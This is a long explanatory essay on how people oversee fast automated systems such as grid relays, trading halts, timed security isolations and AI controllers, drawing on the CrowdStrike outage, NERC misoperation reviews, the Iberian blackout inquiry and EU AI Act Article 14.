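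Most solar, wind and battery plants connected to the Texas transmission grid must now keep running indefinitely at 58.8 hertz or above. Plants that meet this rule would not have started a timer at the frequencies of that night. Where equipment can tolerate it, removing the time limit is better than lengthening the veto window because nobody has to notice the problem.

Even nine minutes can be short in a busy control room. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. At that rate, 150 alarms would arrive before the timers ran out. The laboratory is developing an AI tool that would show operators each alarm's priority and how much time they have to act.

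### A halted market

American stock exchanges use delays to interrupt sudden price movements. The rules come from the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which the Securities and Exchange Commission approved as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. For most large companies' shares, trades must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, the limits are $23.75 and $26.25.

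Suppose the lowest price at which anyone will sell a share falls to its lower limit of $23.75. If traders do not fill or cancel all the orders at that limit within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five, after which all markets may resume trading. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, says the aim is to prevent large, sudden price moves.

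The 15 seconds are probably most useful to trading software, which can submit new orders immediately. The five minutes give people time to find out whether the price is responding to news or to someone's mistake, and to cancel orders their own software has placed. Each trader can therefore veto their own next trades, but not anyone else's.

A five-minute pause works because people can stop a market and keep it in the same state. The company's factories keep running, shareholders keep their shares, and nobody can sell at a panic price. A pause can still cause harm if related markets keep moving. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Traders had trouble pricing a fund when some of its shares were not trading, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Regulators and exchanges later changed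 how trading reopens after a pause.

Holding still must therefore be safe for as long as the delay lasts, and for everyone it affects. The cases so far meet this condition to very different degrees:

| Delay | Length | What it allows time for | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup relay | 0.3–0.4 s | A nearer breaker to open | Fault current keeps flowing |
| Reactor depressurisation | About 2 min | A pump to work and an operator to judge it | The water level may keep falling |
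| Texas generator timer | At least 9 min | The grid's frequency to recover | More plants may fail |
| Stock-trading pause | 5 min, or 10 if extended | Traders to reconsider | That share does not trade |

The five seconds that TCAS allows pilots to respond do not meet the condition, because the two aircraft keep converging during that time. Designers allow the delay because pilots need it, and would shorten it if they could. A railway could more easily wait for a person's decision before restarting a stopped train, because the train can normally stand still until someone has checked the line.

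### Acting first, for a limited time

When waiting is dangerous but the action is easy to reverse, a machine can act at once and make the action temporary. Security software might isolate a computer for 15 minutes and alert an analyst, who can confirm the isolation, end it early or let it lapse. The trading pause works similarly once it has begun, since it lasts no longer than five minutes unless the exchange extends it.

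This design avoids the harm of acting late, but the person can only shorten a wrong action, not prevent it. In the earlier example with *f* at 1%, suppose that a wrong isolation does 5 units of harm if it ends within 15 minutes and 100 if the analyst confirms it. The analyst still recognises 60% of the wrong ones. The expected loss from wrong isolations is 0.1 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100) = 4.3. Failing to confirm 1% of right ones adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.8, for a total of 6.1. The right-hand column below shows what happens if nobody is at the desk 5% of the time.

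| Design | Expected loss, analyst always present | Expected loss, analyst absent 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, with no veto | 10 | 10 |
| Waits, then acts unless the analyst cancels | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Acts at once, but lapses unless the analyst confirms | 6.1 | 14.8 |

The temporary action is the best of the three when an analyst is always present, because right actions are nine times as common as wrong ones and none of the right ones is delayed. It becomes the worst when the analyst may be absent, because it ends after 15 minutes if nobody answers, and a real attack then resumes. A delayed action goes ahead if nobody answers.

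To reduce this risk, a company could set the software to renew the isolation automatically while signs of an attack continue, although a persistent false signal would then also keep the computer offline. The software could also call a second analyst before the time runs out, or restore only part of the connection at first, such as access to email but not to other computers on the network.

The first few minutes of the action must also be tolerable. They usually are for an office laptop, but not for the water-pump workstation in the earlier example if the tank has only six minutes of room left. Temporary action also works poorly for large power plants, since many need hours to restart after disconnecting. If neither waiting nor acting briefly is safe, people have to decide in advance what the machine should do.

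### Short windows and automatic assent

A person may have enough time to press a veto button but too little to judge whether to press it. Sharkey (2018) raises this objection to autonomous weapons in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for a United Nations meeting of experts. He rejects designs in which a computer selects a target and a person has a short time to veto the attack. He argues that the short window would reinforce automation bias and leave the operator no room to doubt the computer's choice, so the operator would usually let the attack proceed.

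Sharkey argues against both the short veto and approval of the computer's choice, citing an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who had to approve them were significantly less accurate. This result shows that people can accept a machine's mistakes even when it needs their approval to act. It is weaker evidence that a short veto window makes this worse, because the design he describes required approval.

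The objection matters for infrastructure even if the effect is modest. If automation bias reduced *q* from 60% to 20% in the original example, the benefit of the delay would fall from 6 to 2. The harm from lateness alone would be 2.7, so the delay would do more harm than good even if the person never vetoed a correct action.

Lengthening the veto window helps where waiting does little harm, as in a halted market, but in the earlier table a 120-second delay was worse than none. Where waiting does more harm, training the supervisor may work better. If training halved the supervisor's median response time to 15 seconds, a 30-second delay would produce a net benefit of about 3.0, nearly twice the best result in that table.

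Practice can also reduce automatic assent if trainers include wrong actions for people to catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A control room could run such tests on a simulator and measure both *q* and *f*, because measuring only *q* would reward people for vetoing everything.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists enough time to intervene as one of three requirements for supervising an autonomous system, along with awareness of the situation and a means of intervening. It warns that even when all three are met, this kind of supervision is "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias.

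The objection is stronger for weapons than for most protective equipment. Operators can often hold fire, so it may be practical to require a person to deliberately approve every attack, although the same bias can affect that approval. A relay or an antivirus program usually prevents harm by acting, so waiting indefinitely for approval could allow the damage it is meant to prevent.

### When an attacker knows the delay

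Intruders can plan around a delay they know about. If software always waits 60 seconds before isolating a computer, they can prepare the theft in advance and complete it in 50 seconds. A company that estimates *c* from past attacks would then underestimate it. If *c* rose from 3 to 30 in the example with *f* at 1%, the harm from the delay would rise from 4.5 to 28.8, against a benefit of at most 6.

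An intruder can also exploit the veto, for example by taking over an analyst's account and cancelling the isolation. If the isolation is temporary, malicious software could stay inactive until the isolation ends.

Companies can make the delay less predictable by varying it at random. An intruder would then have to plan for the shortest wait, but so would the analyst, who might have too little time to use the veto. It is usually better to delay only the actions that can wait. For example, the software could immediately block large transfers of data out of the network, but give an analyst a minute to cancel before it disables the user's account. It could also skip the delay when signs of serious damage appear, as the Texas rules shorten theirs when the frequency falls. But an attacker might imitate those signs to make the software act before anyone can cancel. A second person should have to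 approve cancelling any action that protects a critical system, ideally from an account that the intruder cannot reach through the same network.

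## Review after the action

When software isolates a computer and then waits for an analyst to confirm the step, a person is checking an action that has already begun. After-the-fact review extends this check to completed actions. People examine what the machine did and have the power to reverse it or change the rules behind it. Because they don't have to finish within a decision window, they can review a relay trip that took a few hundredths of a second as thoroughly as a decision that took an hour.

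"Review" can mean reversal, correction or assigning responsibility. Reversal undoes the action, for example by closing a breaker that a relay opened. Correction changes the setting, rule or equipment that produced the action. Assigning responsibility settles who must answer or pay for the harm. Only reversal affects the action itself, and only where people can still undo its effects. Correction affects later actions, and the prospect of a fine or a lawsuit may make owners more careful.

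### An update that CrowdStrike withdrew in 78 minutes

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update with new criteria for detecting attacks to Windows computers running its software. Computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, according to the company's preliminary review. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. If the crashes were evenly spread over the 78 minutes, about 109,000 computers failed each minute, and withdrawing the update after ten minutes would still have left about a million to repair.

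The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file, but many that already had it crashed again while starting up, before they could fetch the correction. Someone had to start each of these machines in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after entering a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Restoring the computers could not undo the cancellation of roughly 7,000 Delta Air Lines flights.

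An action is easy to reverse only if the means of reversing it still work afterwards. When a relay opens a breaker, they usually do, because the breaker's own controls stay intact. The CrowdStrike update disabled the means of reversing it, as did the Microsoft response that locked administrators out of the accounts they needed to undo it.

Correcting the fault took longer than withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike's full analysis, published on 6 August, found that the new criteria used 21 pieces of input while the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type caused no trouble because they had not checked the 21st. A fault in the company's checking program let the new one through. CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Settling who is responsible takes even longer. Delta sued in October 2024, and in May 2025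 a judge in Georgia allowed much of the case to proceed.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers first have to establish the order of events. In Iberia, two of the large disconnections began about a second apart. If the clock at the later plants had been two seconds slow, the records would have reversed the order and made an effect look like a cause. Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout had to reconcile many records from recorders whose clocks disagreed. A NERC standard, PRC-002, now requires recorders at selected substations to stay within two milliseconds of universal time. But the data only has to be retrievable for ten days, so someone has to notice an event and save the recording promptly.

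The reviewers also need a log of the inputs the machine received and the settings in force when it acted, since a technician may have changed the settings afterward. For a neural network, the log has to identify the exact version of the network and any limits that other software placed on its output. Without these details, reviewers may know that the machine disconnected 200 megawatts but be unable to find out whether it would do so again.

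Reviewers also need a test for correct operation, preferably one written before the event, because an action that happened to end well can otherwise pass as correct. Someone must have the authority to change the settings or suspend the scheme, or the same mistake can recur even after a review has explained it.

### How North American companies review relay trips

PRC-004-6, the NERC standard set out in WECC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, covers most protection on the high-voltage grid. When protection opens a breaker, or a person has to open it because protection failed, the owner has 120 days to determine whether its equipment misoperated. After identifying a cause, the owner has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and assess whether other sites have the same problem. It may instead declare that a correction is beyond its control or would not improve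 reliability.

The owner must carry out the plan, but the standard sets no deadline for finishing it or for finding the cause. An earlier version required owners to keep investigating unexplained misoperations at least once every two quarters, but NERC dropped that requirement in 2019.

Misoperations fall into six categories. Protection can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip needlessly, and each can happen with or without a fault on the grid. Reviewers judge all the protection on a line or transformer together. If two fast systems on a line both fail but a slower one clears the fault and nothing else disconnects, this is not a misoperation.

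PRC-004's clear test makes companies' records easier to compare, but it can miss harmful behaviour. In July 2024, protection systems correctly cleared all six short circuits that preceded the loss of 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand. The standard does not apply to data centres, and its definition of a protection system excludes reclosing equipment, so every company could have followed it and found nothing to correct. NERC found the problem through a separate incident review.

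PRC-012-2 gives owners of remedial action schemes 120 days to analyse an operation and, if they find a deficiency, six months to submit a corrective plan. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting* (2018), written under an older standard, counted any unintended harmful response of the grid as a misoperation of the scheme. Under a similar test for load shedding, reviewers in Spain would have had to ask whether disconnecting customers raised the voltage, even though the relays worked as designed.

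NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives five years of results for ordinary protection:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The most common causes are incorrect settings and faulty relays. NERC takes the trend as a sign that efforts to reduce misoperations are working. The improvement in 2024 is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because misoperations fell by only 3% that year while operations rose by 8%. More faults give relays more chances to operate correctly, which lowers the misoperation rate even if owners have corrected nothing.

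Although the misoperation rate is only about 6%, misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission events that met NERC's criteria for analysis in 2024.

Regional rates vary widely. In the north-eastern region, which includes New York, New England and part of Canada, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. NERC attributes the increase partly to flooding and a change in one company's reporting, but also to equipment that misoperated again before its owner had completed the corrective plan. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a western rate of 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* (Bernhagen, 2026) projects a 2025 rate for the Midwest close to the previous year's, which was nearly 6%.

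Engineers at one company can't learn from a misoperation rate what went wrong at another, so NERC (2026) plans a yearly report that examines misoperations in depth. The first is due by the end of 2026 and will use data going back to the second quarter of 2025, so some of its lessons will come from events about a year and a half old.

### Repeats before the correction

If the conditions for a mistake occur *r* times a year and the correction takes *T* years, the expected number of repeats in the meantime is

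*N* = *r* × *T*

Suppose a relay trips needlessly whenever a neighbouring line has a fault, which happens four times a year. The owner uses all 120 days to identify the misoperation and its cause, then 60 more to write the plan. During those 180 days, the relay will trip needlessly about two more times. If such faults occur at random, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − *e*^(−2), or about 86%.

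| Mistake | Occasions for it | Time to correct | Expected repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, until the plan is due | 4 a year | 180 days | 2 |
| Relay, if the plan takes another year to carry out | 4 a year | 545 days | 6 |
| Security playbook | 1 a day | 1 week | 7 |
| Controller that sends a command every 4 seconds | 7.9 million a year | 1 hour | 900 |

These examples are illustrative, but they show that a fast controller needs much faster correction than a relay does. An error in every command would probably set off an alarm within minutes, though it might not if each error were small.

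NERC published its review of the July 2024 data-centre event six months later. During 2025, data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). According to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* (2026), NERC sent grid companies an alert with recommendations on large loads in September 2025, received their answers in January 2026 and published its findings in March. NERC found, among other things, that some companies did not have contact details for their large-load customers.

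NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) describe a stronger alert, planned for early May, with a list of "Essential Actions". Companies must report their response to such an alert, but NERC cannot enforce the actions as it can a standard. The larger loss in Northern Virginia followed on 22 July. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) puts that loss at 3,000 megawatts within seconds and treats the 2024 event as a precedent that shows why binding rules are coming.

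At least three more losses above 1,000 megawatts occurred in the two years after the first, before any binding standard was in force. Some sites may have voluntarily changed their settings and prevented other losses, and the number of large data centres was growing. But NERC had identified the hazard by January 2025, so after that the correction was delayed mostly because no one had authority over the customers' equipment.

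### The Iberian inquiry

The inquiry into the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was far more thorough than a relay review. ENTSO-E set up an expert panel two weeks after the blackout. Its 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators, and met 16 times. The panel's leaders worked for Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected, although the Spanish and Portuguese operators also had members on it. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes in March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

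Even so, the panel could not explain every disconnection. The trade publication pv magazine reports that several power plant owners said they had no fault records. Distribution companies had no actual output data for generators below one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, and two solar inverter manufacturers volunteered combined figures. According to the panel's summary, quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, the French and Portuguese grid companies supplied their data on time, but collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder.

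The panel did not assign legal responsibility, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) leaves to national authorities. Accident investigators commonly separate finding causes from assigning blame, because people who expect blame have a reason to withhold information. The separation may have helped less in Spain, where companies knew that regulators and courts could read the report. Nobody has shown that fear of liability explains the missing records, and some plants may never have had recorders.

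The panel made 22 recommendations, including a standard way to collect data after future incidents, but others must decide whether to adopt them. Soon after the blackout, before the panel made its recommendations, Red Eléctrica began keeping more conventional plants running to control voltage. Spain's regulator approved new voltage-control rules in June 2025. So operators and regulators can make a provisional correction within weeks if they already have the authority, then revise it when the inquiry ends.

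Blackouts of this size are usually much more than eleven months apart, so a repeat in Spain was unlikely even without a correction. Other grids had less protection, and North Macedonia had an overvoltage blackout only about a week after the panel first met. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a separate panel of 18 published its findings in April 2026, also about eleven months after the blackout it studied.

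### A veto on the next action

Review can amount to a veto on the next action of the same kind. If an engineer finds that a relay tripped because of a wrong setting and corrects it, that prevents every later trip from the same cause. This veto can be better informed than one in real time. The Spanish operators had 19 seconds between the first and second large disconnections, while the panel had months and records from several countries. It can also be better informed than approval before the equipment enters service, because reviewers know what the equipment did in a real disturbance. After the South Australian blackout of 2016, wind farm owners changed the dip-counting settings that nobody had reviewed beforehand.

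This argument holds only if there will be a next action and it resembles the last one. Some emergency schemes act so rarely that reviewers have little evidence to judge them by. Even if a scheme has acted correctly ten times in a row, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, because a scheme with that rate would have a 5% chance of ten straight successes. CrowdStrike had released four earlier updates of the same type as the faulty one without trouble, and by the same calculation, four successes are compatible with an error rate of about 53%.

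Review comes too late to prevent the first mistake, which may be the one that matters when harm is irreversible. Correcting a rule after the Überlingen collision could not help the people who died in it, and an owner who expects to learn from accidents is in effect accepting the first one. Review is therefore a poor substitute for limits or testing where a single action can kill people or black out a country. It suits frequent actions with small, reversible effects, such as isolating office laptops.

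Reviewers can also draw the wrong lesson because they know the outcome. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died, even with identical information about the risks. EPRI criticised Spain's operators for not running the grid more cautiously after the voltage rose at about 10:30, but unlike EPRI's researchers, the operators did not know that a blackout would follow at 12:33. Reviewers could guard against this bias by studying similar mornings when nothing went wrong, to find out how often the same warning signs were harmless.

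If a supplier updates a learned controller's neural network every week, a review that takes 120 days ends about 17 versions later. By then, the version that made the mistake may no longer be in service, and the current one may or may not have the same fault. Retraining the network to correct one response can also change its responses in other situations.

Replay in simulation is a partial answer. Relay engineers already feed recorded voltages and currents back into a relay to see whether it makes the same decision. A company could keep every version of a learned controller and run the old and new versions on the recorded inputs. This works well for the first decision, but if the new version chooses a different action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and the engineers need an accurate grid model to continue. The missing Spanish records would have limited such a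 test.

Recording near misses gives reviewers earlier evidence about rare failures. If a scheme causes an outage once in ten years but comes close twice a year, reviewers can expect their first near miss within about six months. PRC-004 excludes some useful cases from its count, such as the line on which two fast systems failed and a slower one cleared the fault. Owners may still investigate these cases, but anyone who looks only at the misoperation rate will not see them. Near misses are informative only if they share causes with the accidents, and engineers have to check whether they do.

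Automatic suspension goes further by disarming a scheme after an unexplained action until a person has reviewed the action. The conflict monitor at a road junction already works this way, keeping the signals flashing until someone resets it. Suspension reduces *N* to zero and gives the owner a strong reason to finish the review.

Suspending a scheme means losing whatever it was protecting. A grid company can take one of two duplicate relays out of service fairly safely. But if engineers suspended the Jim Bridger scheme, the plant might have to cut its output by nearly half, perhaps for months if the review took all the time allowed. Returning to the last version that worked would often be less disruptive than suspending the scheme, provided someone had kept that version.

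Suspension is riskier still in cyber defence, because an intruder who knows that one mistaken isolation will get the software suspended has a reason to provoke one. While it investigates, the company could instead require the software to get an analyst's approval before each isolation. An analyst would then have to be on duty until the review ended.

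## Whether a system counts as overseen when no one can stop each action

Limits, delays and later reviews all give people some control over fast machines, but none of them lets anyone stop a relay trip that takes a few hundredths of a second. That suggests a simple argument:

1. People oversee a system only if they have the power to stop its harmful actions.
2. Nobody can stop an action that takes less than a second.
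3. So nobody oversees a system whose actions take less than a second.

If a system counts as overseen only when someone can stop each action, then nobody oversees protection relays, airbags or firewalls, however many engineers and inspectors work on them. A law that requires human oversight of AI would also keep AI out of such equipment.

### Two meanings of "stop"

The second premise is true of a single action that has already begun. An operator might press a button within a second but could not judge a short circuit in that time.

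However, people can prevent many sub-second actions by intervening earlier, either by disarming a scheme or by correcting its settings.

The phrase "stop its harmful actions" can therefore mean stopping each harmful action before it takes effect (the strict sense) or putting an end to harmful actions of that kind (the loose sense). The second premise is true only in the strict sense, so defending the argument requires defending the first premise in that sense too.

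A reasonable defence of requiring that someone be able to stop each action is that correcting a rule later does not help the people harmed by the first mistake. A looser test might also let almost any company claim to oversee its machines, because an owner can always scrap them.

If oversight required the power to stop each action, much of what people call oversight of other people would not count. A hospital's medical director cannot stop each cut that a surgeon makes, and a police inspectorate cannot stop an officer from pulling a trigger. They oversee by setting rules, checking training, examining what happened and removing people who break the rules. Unlike surgeons and police officers, a relay cannot use its own judgement and answer for it. That is a good reason to insist that someone answers for the relay's settings, but it does not show that this person must be able to stop each trip.

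A better first premise would require the power to stop a system before it does more harm than people could reasonably accept. If each mistaken action does harm *h*, and the mistake recurs *N* times before someone corrects it, the total is

harm = *h* × (1 + *N*)

Suppose a needless relay trip costs $5,000 and recurs twice before the owner corrects the setting. The total is $15,000, which a grid company might accept. A controller that makes a $200 mistake every four seconds for an hour costs about $180,000. If a single mistake could black out a whole region, even *N* = 0 would be too many, and people would need to limit the scheme in advance or not install it.

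On this test, the veto people need depends more on the possible harm than on the speed of the action. The test does not specify who decides what harm is acceptable. Customers who would lose power rarely have a say, although those in Ontario can ask to be excluded from automatic disconnection.

### Two relays and a button

Two otherwise identical relays might each wait 100 milliseconds after detecting a fault before ordering a breaker to open. The second also has a light and a cancel button in the control room. The light comes on when the relay detects a fault, and the button works for those 100 milliseconds.

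The button does almost nothing to prevent harm, because an alert person takes about 213 milliseconds to press it and it can cancel a trip only during a 100-millisecond window after each fault. Any press within that window would be an accident or a guess. Such accidents would be rare. If the line has 20 faults a year, the button works for only two seconds a year, so staff who knock it ten times a year at random moments would cancel a trip by mistake about once in 1.6 million years. A button that jams in the pressed position would be more dangerous, since it could block every trip until someone noticed.

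The button mainly changes the paperwork. It lets the owner of the second relay state on an inspection form that an operator can cancel the relay's actions. After a harmful trip, the log will show that the operator did not cancel it.

A definition of oversight that counts the second relay as overseen but not the first therefore depends only on whether there is a button. This leaves open whether people oversee both relays or neither, and someone who accepts the strict premise can consistently answer "neither".

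Suppose the first relay's owner reviews every trip, tests the settings and can take the relay out of service because another one protects the same line. Nobody at the second relay's company has opened its log in ten years. Most people would probably say the first company oversees its relay better, even though only the second has a cancel button.

### Giving operators the final say

In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC said that operators should have final input on the actions AI generates. NERC's standards also cover thousands of relays that act without human approval, but engineers who approve a relay's threshold know when it will trip. They cannot predict as well when a neural network will act, and an operator's judgement of each action could partly make up for that.

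Requiring an operator's final input works only if the operator has time to judge. NERC's position is therefore practical for advice on rerouting power over the next half hour. When a controller must act within 100 milliseconds, the operator has no time to judge, so a grid company that took the requirement seriously would have to veto the deployment of learned controllers in such loops. That may be the right policy for now, because conventional relays clear short circuits well and nobody has shown that a learned emergency controller does better on a live grid.

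The US agency CISA and its partners take a similar but more flexible view in their guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The partners are Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies, including the US National Security Agency, which announced the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

The agencies advise owners to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes the control logic itself, they say owners should use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, and that people are responsible for physical safety.

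CISA and ASD's ACSC do not ask for human approval of every fast action. They note that some industrial controllers already run small trained models, for example to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Conventional automation can be as fast as AI, so the agencies accept sub-second action without a live veto when engineers can predict what the equipment will do.

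### Accepting full automation

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match different kinds of human control to different tasks in critical infrastructure. People should set goals and limits in a crisis, approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service, and supervise steady operation. But for balancing a grid within milliseconds or preventing cascading electrical failures, where people are "physically too slow to act", Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation if its design and safeguards make it safe. The argument for automation here is that waiting for a person would allow the damage it is meant to prevent.

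Their paper also raises two problems for this position. First, they accept greater autonomy only if people can still monitor and interrupt the system, which makes sense for a millisecond controller only if "interrupt" means switching it off between events. Second, they list preventing cascading failures among the tasks suited to full automation, yet they also argue that AI copes badly with these failures because they can differ from anything in its training data.

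Oversight would therefore have to rely heavily on the safeguards around the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from ISO, the international standards body, on using conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over near a safety limit, is one way to build such safeguards.

### Oversight in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Interventions can include redesigning or retraining the system, so a person can oversee it without stopping individual actions.

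They recommend at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs. In the systemic layer, engineers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts.

One example is air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends routes that avoid conflicts. Controllers can accept, change or reject each recommendation, and can disable a faulty tool. Engineers study the logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, and auditors can suspend the system.

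A relay could have the systemic and compliance layers but not a useful real-time one. The air traffic example gives little support for relying on those two layers alone, because controllers also have a real-time veto and usually enough time to use it. Gaube and colleagues' remark about systems in which many AI agents interact is more relevant. They accept that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and suggest that the systems may need guardrails that people set before deployment.

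Their measure of effectiveness is useful for assessing the two relays. The cancel button adds no effective oversight because it does not reduce harm. Reviewing every trip may reduce harm, and the company can check by counting needless trips before and after the reviews begin.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their test adapts a theory of moral responsibility, and neither of its two conditions requires a person to be able to stop each action.

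The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A relay that trips for short circuits on its own line but not for distant ones meets this condition well. Some of the relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in April 2025 met it poorly, because they tripped at voltages the plants should have withstood.

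The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to be able to understand what it can do. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Probably no one met this condition for the South Australian blackout of 2016, because nobody understood how the turbines' settings and the level of imports would combine.

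This account explains why a timely human intervention can fail, as it did at Überlingen, and why a system can still be under human control when no one can veto its actions as they happen. A well-tested relay, for example, may behave much as its engineers intended.

Deciding whose reasons a system should respond to is harder. The transfers to backup power in July 2024 served the data centres' purposes but not the grid operator's. Tracing can also fail as staff change. The engineer who chose a relay's settings may have retired 15 years ago, so the owner needs to name someone who understands the settings now and has authority to change them.

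### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the danger of a nominal veto. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide blame. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning to the safety driver sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

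Nobody could have acted on that warning, but investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to manage the risk that its drivers would stop paying attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

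The operator of the second relay would have a much better defence than the Tempe driver, because paying attention would not have helped. But an incident report might record only that the operator "did not cancel". Companies could reduce the risk of unfair blame by logging the length of the decision window next to the operator's response. A missing response is not evidence of carelessness if the window was 100 milliseconds.

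The strict first premise also faces a practical objection. If regulators require someone who can stop each action, the cheapest way to comply may be to install a useless button and put an employee next to it. But without the requirement, owners might claim that nobody was responsible for what the machine did. Naming the people responsible for the settings and for the decision to install the machine would address both problems.

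### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 14*, gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to the article from the amendments adopted that month.

Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

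- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article probably does not give people a veto over each action, although a strict reader could interpret "any particular situation" that way. One of the listed options is reversing an output, which people can do only after the system has produced it. The stop function halts the system, which is possible between actions. For certain biometric systems, the article usually requires at least two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Legislators therefore knew how to require approval of each action, but did so only for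 those systems.

The proportionality clause probably allows a learned controller to act within milliseconds if people can disarm it, reverse its actions where possible and monitor its performance. But speed alone does not justify weak oversight, because oversight must also match the risk. A fast controller that could black out a city would need stronger safeguards than one that could only dim some street lights.

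Stopping an AI system that protects a power line puts the line in danger unless a conventional relay takes over or the line disconnects. The stop button should therefore trigger one of these safe states instead of only switching the AI off.

Reviewing a system's actions afterward would probably not be enough to satisfy Article 14, and neither would a one-time decision to install the system, because people must be able to oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) note that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so companies may have to wait for a court case to get a definitive answer. These guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate ones on what high-risk systems must do.

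### Which systems must comply, and when

An ordinary relay, which compares a measurement with an engineer's threshold, is not an AI system under the Act, and neither are traffic conflict monitors or most remedial action schemes. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes those that only follow rules written by people. CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI more broadly, to include some rule-based industrial control programs, although their advice is mostly about machine learning.

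The EU AI Act classes AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Aircraft, trains and cars come under separate product laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that a system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

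The Commission gives examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, part of its draft guidance:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
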